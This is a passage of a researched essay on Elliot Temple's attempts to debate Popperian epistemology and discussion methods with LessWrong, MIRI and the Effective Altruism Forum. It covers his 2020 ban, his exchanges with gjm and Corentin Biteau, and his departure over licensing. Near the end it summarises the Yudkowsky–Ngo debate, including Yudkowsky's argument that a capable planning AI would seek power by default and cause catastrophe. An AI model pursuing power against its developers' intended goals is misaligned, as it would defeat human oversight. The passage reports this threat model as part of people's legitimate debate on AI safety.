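Much of the thread was about Temple himself. ChristianKl and Temple argued at length over whether he had been an editor of *The Beginning of Infinity* in any formal sense. Temple said Deutsch had put the word "especially" before his name in the acknowledgements. Shpitser thought Temple had been the smartest person in the room for too long, and that Yudkowsky had the same problem. Temple answered that he had once assumed many people were smarter than him, and had spent years being disappointed. In support, he cited an essay in which Yudkowsky attacks the idea that you need enough status before you may try something ambitious.

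JenniferRM's criticism was more useful. She had searched Temple's website until she found a summary of Popper in plain language, and she urged him to write a series like it. She wanted it to explain what induction is, why people believed in it, and how believing in it makes them fail at what they are trying to do. Temple asked why he should rewrite Popper's and Deutsch's books when people wouldn't read the originals. He added that he could hardly write one document for everybody when LessWrong had no agreed position to address.

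She then said more bluntly that his posts looked like spam because he kept linking to websites where he sold consulting. She also couldn't tell which problem of induction he meant. He hadn't mentioned David Hume, who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, or Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations support conflicting predictions if you describe them with odd enough words. He also hadn't mentioned recent results in machine vision. As someone thinking about software, she saw Hume's argument as no more of an obstacle than Zeno's paradox is to walking.

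The charge of spam was unfair to someone whose sites held, by his count, thousands of free essays, but her request for a plain statement was a good one. Temple complained that people wouldn't read his existing work and had no specific criticism of it, but she had read some of it and told him which part worked. Kaj Sotala, another member, advised him to think of rewriting as part of finishing a piece, since writing meant to persuade isn't done until it persuades its readers, but Temple saw this only as a request to do the same work twice.

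Yet Temple did produce something close to what she wanted. In reply to a member called Viliam, he posted part of a plain-language introduction to critical rationalism that he was writing. Viliam read it and raised objections. He asked how an onlooker could decide between a scientist and a crackpot who each think they have demolished the other's arguments, without judging one of them more probably right. Temple said to look at whether the crackpot responds to the issues and answers questions. Viliam wasn't satisfied. He argued that Temple himself relied on induction whenever he expected the laws of physics to hold tomorrow, and that labels such as "refuted" and "not refuted" were a probability scale with very few values.

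Viliam had now done what the letter invited people to do and said where he thought the mistake lay. Temple told him that he was "grossly ignorant" of critical rationalism and didn't have a clear idea of what he meant by induction. Fallibilist said that critical rationalists had answered the objection long ago, and told him to search for what the writer Rafe Champion had said about it. Under the rules of Paths Forward, one of them should have linked to the passage that answers Viliam and taken responsibility for it. Temple complains when Popper's critics refer to essays they won't name, and Viliam could have made much the same complaint.

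### The discussion that turned into a dispute about discussion

gjm had already tried to debate induction with Temple, on LessWrong's Slack chat. Under the letter he reported that Temple took exception to how he was conducting himself, essentially because he wasn't following Paths Forward, and from then on wasn't interested in discussing induction. Temple's version was that gjm had been hostile to keeping track of the points he hadn't answered, to talking about discussion methods, and to using references. gjm denied this. He said he had read the relevant pages on Temple's sites, and that it was Temple who had switched from Popper to methodology.

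One of the things they had discussed was an argument in which Popper splits the support that evidence gives a hypothesis into two parts. A die shows how it works. Before you look, the chance of a six is 1/6. If you learn that the number is even, it rises to 1/3, so the evidence has added 1/6. "It is a six" is equivalent to two claims taken together:

| Claim | Chance before | Chance once you know the number is even | Change |
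|---|---|---|---|
| It is a six or even | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| It is a six or odd | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The changes add up to the original 1/6. Popper calls the first claim's gain deductive support because the claim follows logically from the evidence. He calls the other change inductive support. It can't be positive in any example, so he concludes that there is no such thing as induction.

gjm accepted the arithmetic but said that the names were doing all the work. If you call the parts "support term 1" and "support term 2", nobody will think that anything has been refuted, because Popper gives no reason to identify the second with what people mean when they say that evidence supports a theory. This is a specific criticism of a specific argument. When gjm repeated it in 2020, Temple said that this argument wasn't what had convinced him, and that he had probably brought it up because someone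 asked for mathematics.

gjm said in 2020 that the Slack discussion with Temple had largely broken down, with each blaming the other, before moderators banned Temple for copying conversations to his own forum without people's consent. Temple no longer remembered whether one of them had stopped the discussion or it was still going when he was banned. He said he was banned without warning for an alleged violation of privacy.

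Temple wants to agree on methods first because debates without agreed methods tend to stop before anything is resolved. But if critics have to accept Paths Forward before he'll discuss anything else, a critic who thinks it is mistaken can't correct him about induction.

In August 2020 gjm offered to write a post explaining his position, on the condition that he and Temple didn't go back to arguing about methodology. He also said briefly that we should prefer simpler propositions, other things being equal, and that this gives us something like induction because theories in which things change for no reason tend to be more complicated. Temple agreed to a post but said he would mostly prefer published literature, which would be more polished and comprehensive. This preference was odd, because in 2017 Temple had asked for a person to answer for "gjm-LW", and gjm was now offering to do so.

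### No reply from MIRI

Yudkowsky didn't comment on the letter, and nobody there replied on MIRI's behalf. Neither he nor MIRI seems to have answered elsewhere. Earlier that month, gjm had said that Yudkowsky was unlikely to be interested in a debate with Temple. A LessWrong member who had talked to Yudkowsky about such demands later wrote that the perception that he is obliged to respond to people was a primary reason he had stopped engaging with the site. If that is right, pressing authors to answer everyone can leave critics with fewer answers.

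One unanswered letter doesn't show that MIRI had no way of hearing about its mistakes, and Temple accepts that someone who receives too many questions will leave most of them unanswered. But without at least a form letter in reply, he couldn't tell whether someone at MIRI had read his criticism and rejected it or nobody had read it.

### The 2020 ban

The list of curi's posts shows none between the open letter and 21 July 2020, followed by 14 in under seven weeks. These were better received than the earlier ones. Twelve have positive scores, and only one, about ending discussions rationally, has a negative score. Three return to the conjunction fallacy, and their titles now present the experimental results as something to explain, for example by social pressure. On 18 August he posted an update to his commenting policy.

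Temple's last post of 2020 is dated 4 September. Later that month, the moderators announced in *Open and Welcome Thread September 2020* (2020) that they had banned him for two years, along with a user called Periergo. They said the reasons for the two bans were almost completely separate. They wrote that Periergo seemed to have joined mainly to attack Temple and had harassed him elsewhere, for example by signing him up for floods of email. They also wrote that Temple's account was by far the most downvoted in LessWrong's history.

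Max Kaye, a member of Temple's forum, argued against the ban. The user lsusr, who defended it, had said that Temple was being banned for wasting time with long, unproductive conversations, and that he had threatened someone by saying he would copy their exchange to another site. Kaye replied that quoting a public discussion to criticise it isn't a threat, and that no published rule prohibited unproductive conversations. He also said that the moderators hadn't warned Temple, who had just made his commenting policy less demanding and might well have changed more if asked. Others in the thread answered that a forum can decline to have someone back, as a host can with a guest who spoiled the last party, and that the people who run it have to consider everyone who uses the site.

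The moderators were entitled to decide who posts on the forum. But Kaye has a point about the lack of a warning, which would have taken one message and told Temple exactly what to change. The ban expired in September 2022, and Temple returned to the forum in 2026.

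## Temple's challenge to effective altruists

In 2022 Temple took his argument to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. He said he was raising it there because he respected EA more than other groups. EA aims to apply reason and evidence to charity. According to the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page, organisers announced a contest for critical writing about EA on 1 June that year and named the winners on 1 October.

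### Three questions

Temple began by asking whether anyone there offered organised debate under a written method, with rules for things like starting, stopping and keeping track of open points. He accepted that people may normally ignore comments, but he wanted an alternative for those willing to commit themselves. The one person who answered guessed it would be hard to get anyone to promise to keep replying after they had tired of the debate. This person added that research by a group called Ought suggested that fully resolving every branch of a debate can take a great deal of effort.

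Temple took this as a no and asked what EA used instead to resolve disagreements. A reader suggested several ideas, such as outlining arguments and tagging estimates so that software could compare them, and asked for Temple's. Temple had some but wouldn't share them yet, because he thought most members would deny there was a problem and he wanted them to care about it first. This was a poor tactic, since the reader had just asked him for a solution.

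His third question, *How Is EA Rational?* (2022), got several substantial replies. Thomas Kwa listed reasons why EA takes better actions than most movements, including openness to criticism, "a decent method of filtering it", and similar goals among its members, who therefore spend less energy on preventing corruption. He doubted that structured debate would make a huge difference, since debates within EA aren't adversarial, but said a good method would be valuable if someone found one. Another commenter pointed out that people can exploit debate rules too, for example by boring busier opponents until they give up.

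Temple replied to Kwa's list point by point in *Fallibilism, Bias, and the Rule of Law* (2022). He objected that most of it amounted to trying to be rational or trusting yourself to be, when people need written rules that work despite their biases. He had a good point about the filter, because nobody can check which kinds of criticism an unwritten filter keeps out.

He also thought it naive to rely on shared goals instead of strong defences against embezzlement. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, one of EA's largest donors, of fraud. The collapse counts against relying on shared values, although FTX wasn't a charity and an auditor is more likely than a debater to find missing money.

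### Whether EA ignored him

Temple's main charge was that nobody in EA takes responsibility for making sure critics get answers. If members ignore a criticism that turns out to be right, he argued, no one is to blame, because answering it was no one's job. In a later post on the Progress Forum, a site for people interested in how societies advance, he wrote that each member thinks someone else can answer, and when hundreds of people think so, nobody does. He said that EA had "largely ignored" his criticism despite often saying it wanted criticism.

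His posts attracted less attention than other posts about how the community thinks and behaves. The last three posts in this table come from the EA Forum's *Criticism of the effective altruism community* and *Community epistemic health* listings.

| Post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Temple's question about alternatives to debate | −5 | 5 |
| Temple's offer to find errors in texts | 15 | 29 |
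| Temple's recorded talk with a member called Emrik | 17 | 2 |
| "Norms and features for the Forum" (May 2022) | 62 | 16 |
| "Bad Omens in Current Community Building" (May 2022) | 595 | 132 |
| "Doing EA Better" (January 2023) | 270 | 384 |

The last two were unusually successful, so most critics could expect much less. But they show that the forum didn't ignore criticism simply because it was criticism. The forum also wasn't especially hostile to Temple, whose profile shows 306 karma, the forum's running total of votes.

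The people who refused to debate him don't fit his explanation very well either. One had put quotation marks around a paraphrase of Temple's words. He corrected it, but said that a discussion of quotation norms was very unlikely to be worth the effort. Another member, after an exchange about misquoting, declined the kind of debate Temple wanted on any topic, adding that their conversation had been serious, though brief and unstructured. Both had talked to Temple and decided that continuing wasn't worth their time, rather than leaving the job to somebody else. Both were writing for themselves, and Temple doesn't seem to have put his challenge to any of EA's leaders by name.

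The charge is stronger against EA's neglect of Popper. Temple argues that claims about animal welfare, AI or clean water depend in some way on a theory of knowledge, and that hardly anyone in EA can name a refutation of Popper they would defend, or an expert who could debate it for them. Someone who studies factory farms can easily assume that a philosopher somewhere has dealt with Popper's arguments.

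Temple suggests that anyone who cares enough can follow the Paths Forward method on the movement's behalf and admit publicly where it has no answer. He doesn't expect everyone to do this, just "more than zero people". A movement with paid staff could manage it, and even a public list of unanswered criticisms would help.

### Finding errors and changing the subject

Temple also offered to find three important errors in any text that a forum member liked. In return, the member had to either debate one of the errors or say that they wouldn't. Four people took part. One submitted a paper arguing against an AI "singularity", in which machines rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. The paper said that good ideas get harder to find, and cited the falling number of new drugs per dollar of research. Temple doesn't believe in the singularity either, but he objected that drug research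 could have slowed for other reasons, and that people who expect a singularity don't base their case on such trends.

Nobody went on to a full debate. The person who had submitted that paper chose not to. Another wrote a long defence of Bryan Caplan's book *The Case Against Education* but withdrew after learning that Temple wanted an extended exchange. By Temple's count, only one of the four had followed the rule about accepting or declining a debate. He called this a major concern for his debate policy proposals, because people might agree to conditions and then break them.

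Still, the offer led one reader to accept three of Temple's four criticisms of an essay on avoiding animal products. He and the reader didn't need to agree about induction first.

Temple's general offer to debate was less inviting. When he posted his talk with Emrik about organising debate better, Temple (2022) asked whether anyone wanted to debate him. A commenter suggested that he list some topics, and Temple replied that the topic didn't matter, because he would "just change the topic" unless it was already a big question such as debate methods or Popper versus Bayes. He thinks these questions come first logically, since a conclusion about poverty depends on what counts as a good argument.

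Settling a question about poverty does depend on philosophy, but people can share enough standards to do it without first agreeing on the philosophy. A Popperian and a Bayesian can both see that a charity has counted the same patients twice. Temple was honest about what he would do and didn't want to lure people in with a topic he meant to drop. But someone who wants to argue about malaria or AI has little reason to accept his challenge.

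### The debate with Corentin Biteau

The only organised debate Temple got grew out of *My experience with my debate policy* (2022), in which he urged others to write their own policies. Biteau commented that he agreed with the points but wasn't sure he would use a debate policy. He said he had time to answer everybody, already tried to do in his mind what Temple recommended, and had changed his views on large questions such as whether industrial civilization is good. He admitted that this might sound like bias, and Temple replied that it did.

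Temple and Biteau made this their topic and agreed on two rules: no misquoting, and no editing or deleting messages. They set no conditions for ending the debate, although Temple had asked for such conditions in his first question to the forum.

Temple asked what would happen if millions of people relied on their own minds as Biteau did. Biteau thought bias would probably be a problem, but he didn't see how to change millions of people. Temple said he only wanted to start with Biteau, or with tens of people. Temple argued that most people who think they have largely escaped bias are wrong, so he should assume Biteau was more likely than not to be wrong about himself. Biteau agreed that he could well be biased, but said he couldn't improve unless someone told him how, with examples.

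Temple was right that Biteau's record didn't settle much, because someone who remembers the times he changed his mind won't remember the times he should have and didn't. The same doubt applies to Temple, who later claimed to Biteau that he would win every debate. Biteau replied that he couldn't know that from the outside.

Temple added that even a completely unbiased person should have written policies, because others could then see that the person was being rational and wouldn't have to take it on trust. Biteau replied, "OK, I may give it a try then." This was early in the debate, and they spent much of the rest on why so few others in EA were interested.

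Biteau thought people wanted examples, ready-made templates and evidence of results. Temple was confused that Biteau valued examples more than concepts, and said he was asking for fish when he should be learning to fish. Biteau replied that he wanted Temple to show him what a fish looks like. The only debate policy he had ever seen was Temple's, and it didn't suit what he did. Temple said this helped him understand, and he later promised more examples.

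Biteau was right about this. A few worked examples are the usual way to explain a policy's purpose, which Temple argued people must understand to tell whether they are using the policy properly. Biteau also rejected the idea that he should take Temple seriously because nobody had found errors in Temple's writing. He said he couldn't find errors in abstract claims about method because there was no result for him to check.

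Biteau had stopped reading Temple's 22-minute article on misquotation after five minutes, and advised him to write shorter posts with summaries and headings. Temple answered that attracting readers and seeking truth are different skills, and that people should judge an article mainly by whether anyone can refute it. But length alone doesn't explain why readers skipped his posts, because "Doing EA Better" takes 70 minutes to read, by the forum's estimate, and has more comments than any other post in the table above.

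Near the end, Biteau announced that he had adopted a debate policy "just to test", and that they would see the results in ten years. Temple had changed what Biteau does, but Biteau never agreed that his old approach had been inadequate. He still thought it made sense for people who don't get challenged to debates to feel they didn't need a policy. Temple conceded that EA is more tolerant than most groups and that he often antagonises people by accident, but he kept to his main claim, and they didn't agree on a conclusion.

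### Why he left

The exchange stopped because Temple was leaving the forum. From 1 December 2022 the forum required new posts to carry a CC BY licence, which lets anyone republish a text, even for money, if they credit the author. On his forum profile, Temple says that people had plagiarised him several times and had put mangled versions of his ideas in commercial books. Credit wouldn't have solved this for him, because he didn't want his name on those versions. He also worried about inaccurate translations. He had about 30,000 words of draft articles about EA when he left, and began posting some of them on his own site.

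Temple invited Biteau to continue on his own forum, which charges $20 to join. Biteau hesitated, saying that he gave all he earned beyond his basic needs to charity, though he later called this an exaggeration. Temple asked whether it wouldn't be worth $20 to have even a 1% chance of finding out that much of the money was going to the wrong causes. It would be for a large donor, if the 1% estimate were right, but any critic could claim the same chance. Biteau eventually asked for free access, and Temple gave it to him.

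Temple had told Biteau he feared that moderators would ban him if he stayed unpopular for too long, as LessWrong's moderators had. But he left the EA Forum voluntarily, over a rule that applied to everyone.

### The debates about AGI that did take place

Since 2022, Temple has written little specifically about AI-risk writers refusing to debate. He told Biteau that he had been interested for years in discussing AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend), but knew no way to get anyone on the other side to engage with him seriously. In the Progress Forum post, he went further and wrote that the EA community was unwilling to hold organised debates about anything, including artificial general intelligence (AGI).

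That claim is false as he worded it. Biteau had debated him under agreed rules, and Yudkowsky, who never answered Temple's open letter to MIRI, had argued about AGI at length with other researchers in late 2021. People at MIRI arranged those conversations as a series and the logs are on the EA Forum. In the last one, Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky discuss an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. Shah had written a summary of that debate and sent it to both men to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them, and Yudkowsky corrected it almost line by line.

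In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky argued that an AI capable of changing the world must be good at planning around obstacles. Since developers will select for that ability without controlling which goals the plans serve, and gaining power helps with most goals, he concluded that we should expect a catastrophe by default. Ngo suggested that a more limited AI might safely help with alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that work powerful enough to save the world is dangerous however the AI does it.

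Ngo also questioned a premise, Yudkowsky's abstract idea of a "consequentialist" planner. He wasn't sure the idea was clear enough to predict anything, and asked for predictions derived from it in advance. Yudkowsky said this was the wrong test for that kind of idea. Their dispute relates to Popper's view that theories should take risks by making predictions that could fail. Temple had told Biteau that people in EA won't engage when someone challenges their fundamental premises, but Ngo and Yudkowsky did engage.

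Temple offers, and asks of others, a debate open to any critic who meets the terms. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was talking to people he already considered worth his time. They knew the subject, so they could get to the hard points quickly, but they were unlikely to bring up a mistake they all shared. If reasoning in probabilities is a mistake, for instance, a critic from another school would probably have to tell them.

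The series ended with an invitation for readers to post questions, and Yudkowsky, Ngo, Shah and two others were due to take part. A stranger could have asked about induction there, but nobody had promised to answer every question or to keep discussing it if the questioner was unconvinced.
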